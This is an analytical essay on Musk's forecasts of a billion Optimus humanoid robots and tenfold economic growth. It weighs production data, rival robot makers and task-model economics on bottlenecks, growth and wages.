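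Tesla has not said how many Optimus robots it has built. Musk again gave no number in December, and Tesla's quarterly report has a dash in place of Optimus's production capacity (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). The reported weekly rates allow a rough estimate. At 500 a week, Tesla would have built about 11,000 robots from August through December. If output had jumped to 1,000 a week at the beginning of October, the total would be about 17,500.

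Musk had planned for far more robots. Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!* quotes him telling investors that the "normal internal plan" for 2025 was roughly 10,000 and that Tesla would probably manage several thousand. The financial site LongPort reports a plan for 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, and says Musk reportedly abandoned the 2025 target mainly because of problems with the robot's hand. Tesla is very unlikely to have built thousands in 2025 if it was still making only a few dozen a week the following spring. The estimate above for 2026 is between a fifth and just over a third of the 50,000 planned. No outside customer has received a robot.

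Musk has also pushed back the date for mass production. In October 2025 he expected it to begin by the end of 2026. He now expects large-scale production and the first deliveries to other companies around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Those companies would use the robots for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. Wayt reported in *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call* that when asked on another earnings call when production would start, Musk said he had to "inject some reality into the situation".

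Since a Tesla event in October 2024, Musk's target price for the robot has been $20,000 to $30,000 once the company makes it in very large numbers. Tesla has not sold the robot to outside customers, so it has not yet had to show that it can meet that price. The price also means little until Tesla knows how long a robot lasts, since a $20,000 robot that wears out in a month would cost $20,000 a month to replace.

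It makes sense for Tesla to build thousands of robots that are not yet useful if it needs them to collect data, and going from dozens a week to hundreds within months is quick. The company is also preparing to make far more before the robots are useful. It has installed most of a line in Fremont that is meant to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, although Musk said in October that reaching this rate would take at least another year. A second factory, in Austin, Texas, is meant to build 10 million of the fourth version a year, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports from drone footage that most of the Austin factory's main steel frame was standing by September.

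### American and Chinese rivals

Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots, but counts of shipments vary widely. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, over five times as many as a year earlier. The head of a Chinese industry body put the figure for China alone at more than 40,000, which is 97% of the world total according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

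These firms don't agree on what a humanoid robot is. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated sales of 36,000 in the same six months, including small robots, robots on wheels and robots that only perform pre-programmed movements. It counted just 6,000 full-size humanoids with AI that controls their bodies, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in all of 2025, excluding consumer, military and medical robots, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The narrower counts are the relevant ones for Musk's prediction, because small robots made to dance can't do construction work.

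AgiBot, a Shanghai company, leads on most of these measures. It shipped over 8,600 robots in the first half of 2026 by IDC's count and 9,700 by Counterpoint's, and it had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). More than 300 of them perform and guide visitors at a theme park in Hengqin. ASDA stores use 100 to direct shoppers, and a half-size model there works more than ten hours a day. In a factory in Nanchang, AgiBot's G2 runs tests on tablet computers at the speed of the production line, including checks of their sound and radio emissions.

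The tablet factory is the most impressive of these cases because the robot does a skilled job at a pace it doesn't set. But Gasgoo's account gives no error rate or comparison with human inspectors. The G2 also moves on wheels. On a flat factory floor, legs add cost and a risk of falling but little benefit, so machines that look less human than Optimus could do much of the physical work. That would fit the general prediction about jobs, but not Tesla's plan for selling Optimus.

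AgiBot's main Chinese rival, Unitree, earned 665 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots go mainly to commercial shows and research, and are not yet used in production on a large scale. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says that humanoids are at an early stage of use, mostly in trials, and that cost, technology and customers' acceptance still limit their use (胡, 2026, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*). His admission is more convincing because he has as much reason as Musk to talk up humanoid robots. The company more than tripled its research spending in the quarter, largely to improve its AI models.

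Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of an 11-month factory trial in South Carolina, in which the company's robots put sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. They ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts, or about one every 50 seconds. A person working full time would have worked roughly 1,750 hours in the same period. The forearm, which contains the wrist and much of the wiring for the hand, broke down most often. The trial shows that a humanoid can do one simple, repetitive job for months. Conventional robots have done such jobs for decades, though, and the advantage of a humanoid would be that it could switch quickly to a different job.

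Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla, although Musk claims nobody is close. In Lambert's view, all three companies face the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

Robots have done worse in homes than in factories. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a $20,000 household robot made by 1X. A person with a headset was controlling it from another room, and it still took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. The technology has advanced since then, but better AI alone would not have made that robot quick, because its body was slow even with a human doing the seeing, planning and adapting.

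### Waymo on public roads

Waymo's driverless cars are the largest working example of automation in public spaces. The company, which belongs to Google's parent company, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week in American cities. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. A few years ago many people doubted that this was possible. The record is a serious counterpoint to scepticism about humanoid robots, because city traffic is full of strangers doing unexpected things.

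In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway section closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

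All of Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a mistake by a few can take the whole fleet off the freeway in one day. A human driver who misreads a road closure may lose a licence, but everyone else keeps driving. An economy that relied on a billion similar robots would have the same weakness as Waymo's fleet. For instance, if a fault turned up in how the robots handled gas stoves, a regulator might have to stop every robot cook at once.

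Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and 17 years later it has automated most of one task, driving, in selected cities. Humanoid robots are easier to automate in some ways, because they move slowly, can stop when uncertain, and their developers can build on AI that did not exist in 2009. But a household robot has to handle almost everything in the room, which is harder than avoiding contact, as a car does.

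### One billion robots in ten years

In September 2026 Musk told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that there would be at least one billion humanoid robots within ten years, and perhaps 10 billion in 15 years and 100 billion in 20 (*专访马斯克，这些热点问题回应了！*, 2026). He had also predicted a billion within ten years at the G20 meeting. In May he had given Forbes a more ambitious forecast of at least 100 million by 2031 and possibly a billion.

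Kikar HaShabbat's *מיליארד רובוטים בתוך עשור* (2026) reports that Musk expects a billion robots to produce more than all of humanity. He estimates that each would produce about five times as much as a person, so a billion robots would match five billion workers, and the world has about 3.6 billion. But a week has only 168 hours, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. To produce as much as five people, a robot would have to work faster than a person and almost never stop for charging or breakdowns. Most humanoid robots in use today are slower than people.

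To see what the forecast requires of factories, let *P* be the number of robots built in the first year and let output grow by a factor *g* each year. After *n* years the total is

*P* + *Pg* + *Pg*² + … + *Pg*ⁿ⁻¹ = *P*(*g*ⁿ − 1)/(*g* − 1).

If factories build 50,000 humanoid robots in the first year, about twice IDC's count for the first half of 2026, output would have to almost triple every year (growing by a factor of about 2.87) for the total to reach a billion in ten years. In the tenth year, factories would build about 650 million robots, compared with roughly 90 million cars a year today.

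IDC's figure includes many machines that could not do a person's job. Frost & Sullivan's figure of 6,000 full-size humanoids with AI is closer to what Musk is talking about, and doubling it gives 12,000 a year. At the high end, Bank of America analysts expect shipments of 90,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2026.

| Robots built in year one | Yearly growth needed | Robots built in year ten |
|---|---|---|
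| 12,000 | 3.39 times | about 705 million |
| 50,000 | 2.87 times | about 650 million |
| 90,000 | 2.67 times | about 625 million |

Starting with seven and a half times as many robots lowers the necessary growth factor only from 3.39 to 2.67, so the dispute over how to count humanoids does not settle whether the forecast is plausible. That depends on whether output can nearly triple ten times in a row.

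It has recently grown even faster than that, since IDC's count rose more than fivefold in a year. But it is much easier to grow this fast from a few thousand robots than from a few million. Tesla, one of the fastest-growing manufacturers in history, increased its car deliveries about 1.9 times a year, from about 2,650 in 2012 to 1.31 million in 2022. Apple's iPhone sales grew at about the same rate between 2007 and 2015.

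Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 also implies that output would multiply by about 1.9 each year. If that continued, companies would build a total of about 64 million in ten years and reach a billion in the fifteenth year, around 2040. IDC's forecast for 2030 is lower, at just over 750,000.

Even the growth rate Musk assumes wouldn't produce a billion robots in time either. He assumes that the number of robots could roughly double every year, according to InternetUA's *Маск прогнозує 100 млрд людиноподібних роботів* (2026). By Frost & Sullivan's broad count, the world will have about 100,000 humanoids at the end of 2026. Ten years of doubling would raise that to about 100 million, a tenth of what he predicts. Reaching a billion would take a little over 13 years.

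His forecast for 2031 is harder to defend. On the path from 50,000 robots to a billion, factories would have built only about 5 million after five years. To reach 100 million by then, they would have to increase output more than sixfold every year.

These totals count every robot ever built, including the broken ones. If robots lasted only a year, only the 650 million built in the tenth year would still be working.

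### Parts, energy and robots that build robots

Supplies of steel and plastic are unlikely to stop Musk, because robots are small. At about 60 kilograms each, 650 million robots would weigh about 39 million tonnes, less than a third as much as the cars the world now makes in a year. The phone industry already makes complicated devices in larger numbers, more than a billion a year.

Precise moving parts are a bigger problem. If each robot has 40 motors, including those in the hands, the 650 million robots built in the tenth year would need 26 billion motors, many with their own gears, bearings and sensors. Small, strong motors generally contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, which come overwhelmingly from China. At 2 kilograms a robot, that year's output would take 1.3 million tonnes of these magnets, several times current world production. Engineers may find substitutes, as they have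 for some car motors, but those tend to be heavier or weaker, which is a serious drawback in a robot's fingers.

Musk says that Optimus had no existing supply chain like the one that provides carmakers with wheels and windscreens, so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. Most existing suppliers of humanoid robot parts are Chinese, and Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) credits them for much of the country's lead. According to Zhou, Tesla has been looking at Chinese suppliers for its own mass production. Using them might speed up Optimus, but it would leave the project exposed to any trade dispute between the US and China.

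The world could generate enough electricity for the first billion robots. If each used 500 watts day and night, they would need about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, excluding the data centres that train their models. That is one seventh of the electricity the world generates now. It would be a lot to add in a decade, but China alone has added about that much in the last ten years. The 100 billion robots Musk imagines in 20 years would need 14 times today's world output.

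Musk answers doubts about speed by saying that robots will build robots. The idea is sound in principle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot takes 500 hours of labour to make, including the work of making its parts and mining the metals, and that a finished robot can work 6,000 hours a year. Each robot could then do the labour for 12 new ones in a year. Labour would no longer hold back growth, even at rates well above the tripling that the forecast needs.

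This works only if robots can do nearly all of the labour. If they could do 90% of it, people would still need to supply 50 hours for each robot. For 650 million robots, that is 32.5 billion hours, or the full-time work of about 16 million people, in jobs too difficult for the robots. Robots would also need mines, refineries and factories to work in, and these take years to plan and build even where labour is plentiful.

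Robots that build other robots can't help much at the start either, when Tesla's most urgent problem is making a hand that lasts. The robots now in its factories do a few programmed tasks under supervision, so for the next several years people and conventional machines will have to build nearly all the humanoids. A robot that could assemble another robot's hand, with its cables, tiny gears and soft skin, could probably do most other factory work too. Musk is relying on robots to provide the growth, but they can't do so until engineers solve the problems that now hold Optimus back.

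## How far automation could raise output

If machines took over every job and made exactly what people make now, nobody would need to work, but most of the world would still be poor. World output is about $100 trillion a year, or roughly $12,000 for each of 8.2 billion people. Prices are lower in poor countries, so $12,000 buys more there, but some of the output has to replace worn-out roads, buildings and machines. American output per person is around $90,000. To produce that much for everybody, the world would need more than seven times its current output.

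A rich country could manage with far less growth. American output, divided equally, would already come to about $360,000 for a family of four before taxes and investment, so the main obstacle to a high income for everyone in the United States is how income is distributed. But Musk promises abundance to everyone in the world, which would require the world economy to grow as China's did in the three decades after 1980.

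### Musk's figures

Musk told the G20 meeting in September 2026 that he expects AI without robots to raise global output by 20% to 30%, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year, according to Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026). At the top of that range, output per person would rise from about $12,000 to $16,000. The rest of the increase he predicts would have to come from robots. In 虎嗅网's version of the Isaacson podcast, Musk compares today's AI to whales and dolphins, which have large brains but no hands.

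Reports of the G20 speech differ on how much the robots would add. According to The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US$30 trillion to global economy* (2026), Musk said growth could be ten times greater with humanoid robots. According to 信報's *AI+機械人丨馬斯克料全球經濟增長逾10倍 機械人生產力是人類5倍*, he said the world economy could grow more than tenfold. Ten times an increase of 20% to 30% would make the economy three to four times its present size, or about $37,000 to $49,000 per person. An economy ten times its present size would produce about $122,000 per person.

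Musk's forecast for robots is too low to produce either figure within ten years. The billion humanoids he expects by then, each doing the work of five people, would give the world only 2.4 times as much labour as it has now. If output rose in proportion, it would reach about $29,000 per person. Making the economy ten times as large would take about 6.5 billion such robots.

For work to become optional in 10 to 20 years, as Musk predicts, output would also have to grow very fast. A tenfold rise would require growth of about 12% a year over 20 years, or 26% a year over ten. At the usual rate of about 3%, it would take about 78 years.

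### Tasks and bottlenecks

Economists often study automation with a task model, which treats production as many separate tasks that either people or machines can do. A bottleneck task limits total output because machines cannot yet do it well.

Suppose building a house takes 1,000 hours of labour, and machines become able to do 900 of them instantly and for free. People still need 100 hours for the rest, such as wiring, inspections and meetings with the customer. The same workforce can now build ten houses in the time it used to spend on one. Machines that did those 900 hours of work better wouldn't raise output further, because that work already takes no time. If machines do only 500 of the 1,000 hours, output doubles. In general, when machines do a share β of the work, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − β) times its old level.

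The builder can finish ten houses only if the bricklayers and carpenters retrain as electricians. If they can't, the electricians still wire one house at a time, and the builder finishes no more houses than before.

The tenfold increase in output also requires everyone to keep working full time. If people work a fraction *h* of their old hours, output is 10*h* times its old level. They could work a tenth as much for the same income, or half as much for five times the income, but they can't stop working and have ten times the income. This is a serious problem for Musk's forecast because he predicts both.

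Economists also call these tasks weak links, and the idea behind them the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, who has written much of the recent work on weak links, notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The American economy still grew only about 2% a year, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

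AI might learn to make that decision too, which no earlier computer could. So past growth rates don't rule out much faster growth, but they show that an enormous improvement in one kind of work can barely raise total output.

### When tasks can replace one another

The house example assumes that every house takes exactly 100 hours of human work. In practice, people change the mix of inputs when one becomes cheap. If walls cost nothing and electricians are scarce, customers may choose bigger houses with simpler wiring. A hospital short of nurses can monitor patients with cheap sensors and send a nurse only when something looks wrong.

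Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, allow for this. With equally important tasks, their formula for total output *Y* is, in essence,

*Y* = (*y*₁^*r* + *y*₂^*r* + … + *y*ₙ^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. Between 0 and 1, *r* is negative, so a task that machines do in unlimited amounts adds almost nothing to the sum in brackets, and the scarce tasks limit output. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another, so output can grow without limit.

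Suppose people do all the tasks at first, and machines then do a share β of them in unlimited amounts. If the people replaced spread out over the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)). If they can't change jobs, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ) instead. The table gives output as a multiple of its level before automation.

| σ | Half of tasks automated, people stay put | Half automated, people move | 90% automated, people stay put | 90% automated, people move |
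|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, machines would have to do 80% of tasks for output to rise tenfold, assuming workers could move freely to the remaining tasks. If workers couldn't move at all, machines would have to do 99.5%.

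Nobody knows what σ would be in an economy full of capable robots. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital replaces labour. That estimate comes from past data, and people may find new ways around a bottleneck when everything else is nearly free. But some services are hard to replace with anything else. Jones and Tonetti think people may still be running kindergarten classes and helping elderly patients with dementia through confused nights for decades, though Musk has promised that robots will do both kinds of work.

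They also calculate what AI could add without robots. Software is about 2% of the American economy. If machines could do unlimited software work while everyone else carried on as before, output would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less at σ = 0.3. If machines could do the same for all cognitive work, a third of the economy by their estimate, output would rise by 50% at σ = 0.5 and by about 18% at σ = 0.3.

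Musk's estimate of 20% to 30% for AI without bodies falls between those two results, so he and the economists who stress weak links disagree much less about office AI than their language suggests. Both think that physical work it can't do will limit the gains, though Musk expects robots to remove that limit within a decade or so.

### More code, fewer finished programs

Programming is currently the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI already does much of it and each stage leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

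Developers who used every generation of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved changes to the code). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (versions packaged for others to use). At each stage, somebody still had to check the code, fit it together and decide whether it was ready.

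From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and the human effort in the next, close to the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If code made up half of what the next stage needed, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26% with human effort unchanged.

Low customer use also limited the gains, because unused apps don't make people richer. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet; the data don't show which.

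These figures leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for approval, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

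The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The study covers 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The researchers' main estimate is that it raised output per developer by 46%. The gain was much larger in newer code than in older code, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. The pull requests did not get smaller, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into more requests.

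The bottleneck moved to the people who approve the changes, each of whom had to handle twice as many. The company then automated much of that work too. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. More of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. Programmers did not undo changes more often than before. This is encouraging, but some faults take longer to appear, and He and colleagues did not measure the value of the extra code.

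So a bottleneck need not last. This company got around one in less than a year, with models older than those now on sale. But software is an easy case because the reviewer's work is also digital. If a building company's inspectors can't keep up, it can't solve the problem by installing a program, because inspections include physical work such as climbing into an attic.

### Machines that improve machines

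The ceilings in the table apply only while the share of automated tasks stays the same. Output can keep rising if machines take over more tasks every year, and it can rise faster and faster if they also help invent and build better machines. Musk expects this acceleration. He told the G20 meeting that robots would start making other robots, slowly at first and then much faster, according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026).

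According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of a 2019 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Research consists of many tasks, so it can still be slow when AI designs experiments in seconds but a person must run them in a laboratory.

Jones and Tonetti built the loop into their own model. More output pays for more research, research makes machines better, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. A single number, Φ, sums up the strength of the loop. In a simplified version, income *X* changes over time according to

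d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^Φ,

where *X* starts at 1 and *g* is the initial growth rate. If Φ is 1, growth stays at *g*. If Φ is more than 1, growth speeds up until income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)*g*) years. No real economy can do that, so the result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

Jones and Tonetti ran the full model with two sets of figures. In the first, machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, which makes Φ 0.95. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which makes Φ 2.06. Simulated growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020 and reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential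 tasks always need people.

With the same Φ and starting growth rate, the simplified formula predicts infinite output after about 22 years. In the full model, this takes almost 40 years because weak links slow the loop until machines have taken over nearly all of them. Even on the fast path, output does not reach ten times its 2020 level until the late 2040s.

The slow path depends on a shaky estimate of how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each one was automated, a step they call "heroic". On those estimates, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation actually happened at half the estimated pace, the figure drops to 0.1 percentage points.

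A more basic objection is that the model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, because those would be the most profitable to solve. It adds that the model doesn't separately account for AI that improves itself, or for digital workers that a company can add by buying more chips. These are good objections, and the software company that automated its code reviews is a small example of the first. But a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Tesla still doesn't have a durable robot hand, though it has had a strong incentive to build one for years.

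Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest of Jones's more recent scenarios. The rates differ mainly because Bayesian Investor thinks machines will be able to do the last, most awkward tasks sooner. Either rate would raise output tenfold within 20 years if it lasted.

### Estimates from 2% in ten years to 20% a year

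In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known low estimate, calculating that AI would raise American output by less than 2% over ten years. He estimated that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks and would save about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% for the whole decade, and extra investment adds a little more to output. Aghion and the economist Simon Bunel questioned some of the data and estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti.

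Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his result depends almost entirely on the 4.6%. That figure was a reasonable guess for the chatbots of the time, but it is much too low for AI that can write most of a company's code and has an even chance of finishing a programming task that takes a person a week.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of the world economy, produces some of the highest estimates. In the model, investors pay for chips and research, which allow AI to do more tasks and to run as a growing number of digital workers. Investors then spend part of the extra output on more chips. During automation, the modeled economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year.

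*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. This is consistent with the ceilings in the table. GATE's standard setting corresponds to σ of about 0.61, and at that value the formula for people who move gives a ceiling of about 2.5 times the old output when machines do 30% of tasks. An economy growing 20% a year would take five years to reach that ceiling. After that, growth would slow unless AI had learned to do more tasks.

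Potlogea and Ho also tried less favourable conditions, in which investors are unsure how far automation will go, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and people whose tasks disappear never find new ones. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. They compare this to the fastest growth of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. At that rate, output would increase about tenfold in 20 years.

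The model does badly on what has already happened, though. It implied that the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Its standard version also gives 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They seem right to treat the results as a reason not to rule out explosive growth rather than as a forecast.

GATE is also weak support for Musk because it relies on an assumption he disputes. It assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate any task, and that AI without a body can replace human labour in all of them. Musk argues against the second assumption with his comparison to whales and dolphins. If he is right that AI without robots adds only 20% to 30%, the explosive growth in the model could not begin until factories had built the robots.

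A model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumes full automation within 20 years and gives growth of about 18% a year, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). At that rate, output would rise tenfold in 14 years. This comes closest to what Musk describes, but the model assumes full automation, so it can't be evidence that full automation will happen.

Even if robots could do every task, they would run short of things they can't make. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, describes a model to which users can add land or natural resources that stay fixed however much the economy grows. Musk proposes expanding beyond Earth. He told Isaacson that with robots in space, and a launcher on the Moon to throw material off its surface, the economy could become a million times as large as today's. At 30% growth a year, that would take 53 years. Even then, some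 of what people want from a high income, such as a house by the sea near a big city, would stay scarce.

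## What would happen to wages and the demand for people

Asked at the White House about people without jobs, Musk pointed to work that machines took over long ago. According to Hilotin, he said that whole buildings of people once calculated bank interest and scientific results by hand, and that a laptop with a spreadsheet now does it far faster. He doubted that anyone was "pining to go back and do calculations all day", according to the quote Sri posted.

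He was right about these human computers. Their occupation disappeared without causing mass unemployment, and some of them moved on to better work. Dorothy Vaughan, who led a group of human computers at the agency that became NASA, learned the programming language Fortran when electronic computers arrived and taught it to her colleagues. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) extends the argument to the whole industrial era. It argues that machines have been taking over tasks for about 300 years, ending many particular jobs but never jobs in general. The median American also earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, according to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion.

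But Vaughan could become a programmer only because people still had to decide what the new machines would calculate, write the instructions and check the results. Musk predicts machines that can do all of this, along with nearly all physical work. The people they replace would have to find tasks that machines can't do, and if he is right, those tasks will run out.

New occupations don't get around this problem. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description, such as recognising the expression on a student's face. The apparently new occupation of writing prompts for AI consists of tasks people already did: deciding what result to ask for, typing, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do every small task could therefore do any new job as soon as it was created. The last 300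 years, in which machines could do only some of what people do, are weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do all of it.

### The wage ceiling

An employer will pay a person no more than it would cost to have a robot do the same work. Suppose a robot costs $25,000, the middle of Musk's target range, and works 6,000 hours a year for five years. Its purchase price comes to about $0.83 for each of those 30,000 hours.

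This figure depends heavily on how fast the robot works and how long it lasts. Let *P* be its price, *h* the hours it works each year, *n* the number of years it lasts and *s* its speed compared with a person's. The purchase cost of as much work as a person does in an hour is then

*P* / (*h* × *n* × *s*).

| How long the robot lasts | As fast as a person | Half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $0.83 | $1.67 |
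| 1 year | $4.17 | $8.33 |
| 1 month | $50 | $100 |

A robot that wore out in a month would be no threat to most people's wages.

The employer also has to pay to run the robot. Electricity for a 500-watt robot costs about 8 cents an hour at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. If repairs cost a tenth of the purchase price each year, they add 42 cents an hour, and interest at 8% adds another 21 cents. Supervision costs the most. If a person who earns $30 an hour looks after 20 robots, that adds $1.50 an hour per robot, nearly twice the hourly cost of buying the robot. The total is about $3 an hour for the five-year robot, or $6 for the same amount of work if it works at half speed.

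Hardly anyone in a rich country could live on that. A minimum wage wouldn't help, because an employer who had to pay more than $3 would get the robot instead.

While robots are scarce, companies compete to get them, and an owner can rent one out for nearly as much as a worker would cost. If warehouse workers earn $20 an hour, a robot that costs $3 an hour to own and run can rent for almost $20, and the owner keeps the difference. Wages fall towards $3 only as factories build enough robots to compete for the same work, which would take many years at anything like present production.

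Wages for desk work could fall sooner than wages for physical work, since AI software spreads much faster than robots. An analysis by the investment firm Apollo has already found slower wage growth, but no job losses, in occupations exposed to AI, according to Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026).

### Why pay could rise before it collapses

Machines can raise the pay of people whose work they can't do. When robots lay bricks, demand for electricians rises, but bricklayers who retrain as electricians push electricians' pay back down. Korinek and Suh built both effects into a version of the task model.

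Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of machinery per worker and *A* the general level of productivity. Korinek and Suh set σ, the measure of how easily one task makes up for another, at 0.5. A worker's pay *w* is then

*w* = *A*(1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²)²,

as long as *K* is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). When it is not, there are more people than the remaining human tasks can absorb, so some of them have to compete directly with machines. Everyone's pay then falls to *A*, which is what a machine earns for the same work.

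The table applies this formula to Korinek and Suh's starting values, in which machines can already do 61% of tasks. It sets starting pay at 100 and holds *A* constant.

| Tasks machines can do | Same amount of machinery | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 317 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 490 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 468 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

When machines can do 80% of tasks, pay may be less than half its old level or nearly five times as high, depending on how much machinery people have built. Once machines can do every task, extra machinery no longer helps workers. With ten times as much machinery, full automation would multiply output by 11 but still cut pay by 64%.

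Wages could therefore rise strongly until shortly before machines can do the last few tasks. Even if pay rises over the next several years, Musk's forecast could still be right, and workers could still be harmed if it is.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. In the slowest, each year machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks, and output and total pay both grow by around 2%. In the second, machines can do every task within 20 years. Pay rises slightly at first, then collapses before automation is complete. In the third, full automation takes only five years, and pay collapses after about three. The fourth begins with a burst of automation, as might happen if AI quickly took over desk work, but leaves many harder tasks to people. Pay collapses, then starts to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough machinery to make human work scarce again.

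The fourth version resembles a world in which AI can do office work long before robots can do manual work such as cooking. Office workers would then need manual jobs, so cleaners and nurses would face much more competition for work. Because the recovery takes nine years, it would come late in the working life of someone who lost a career at 55.

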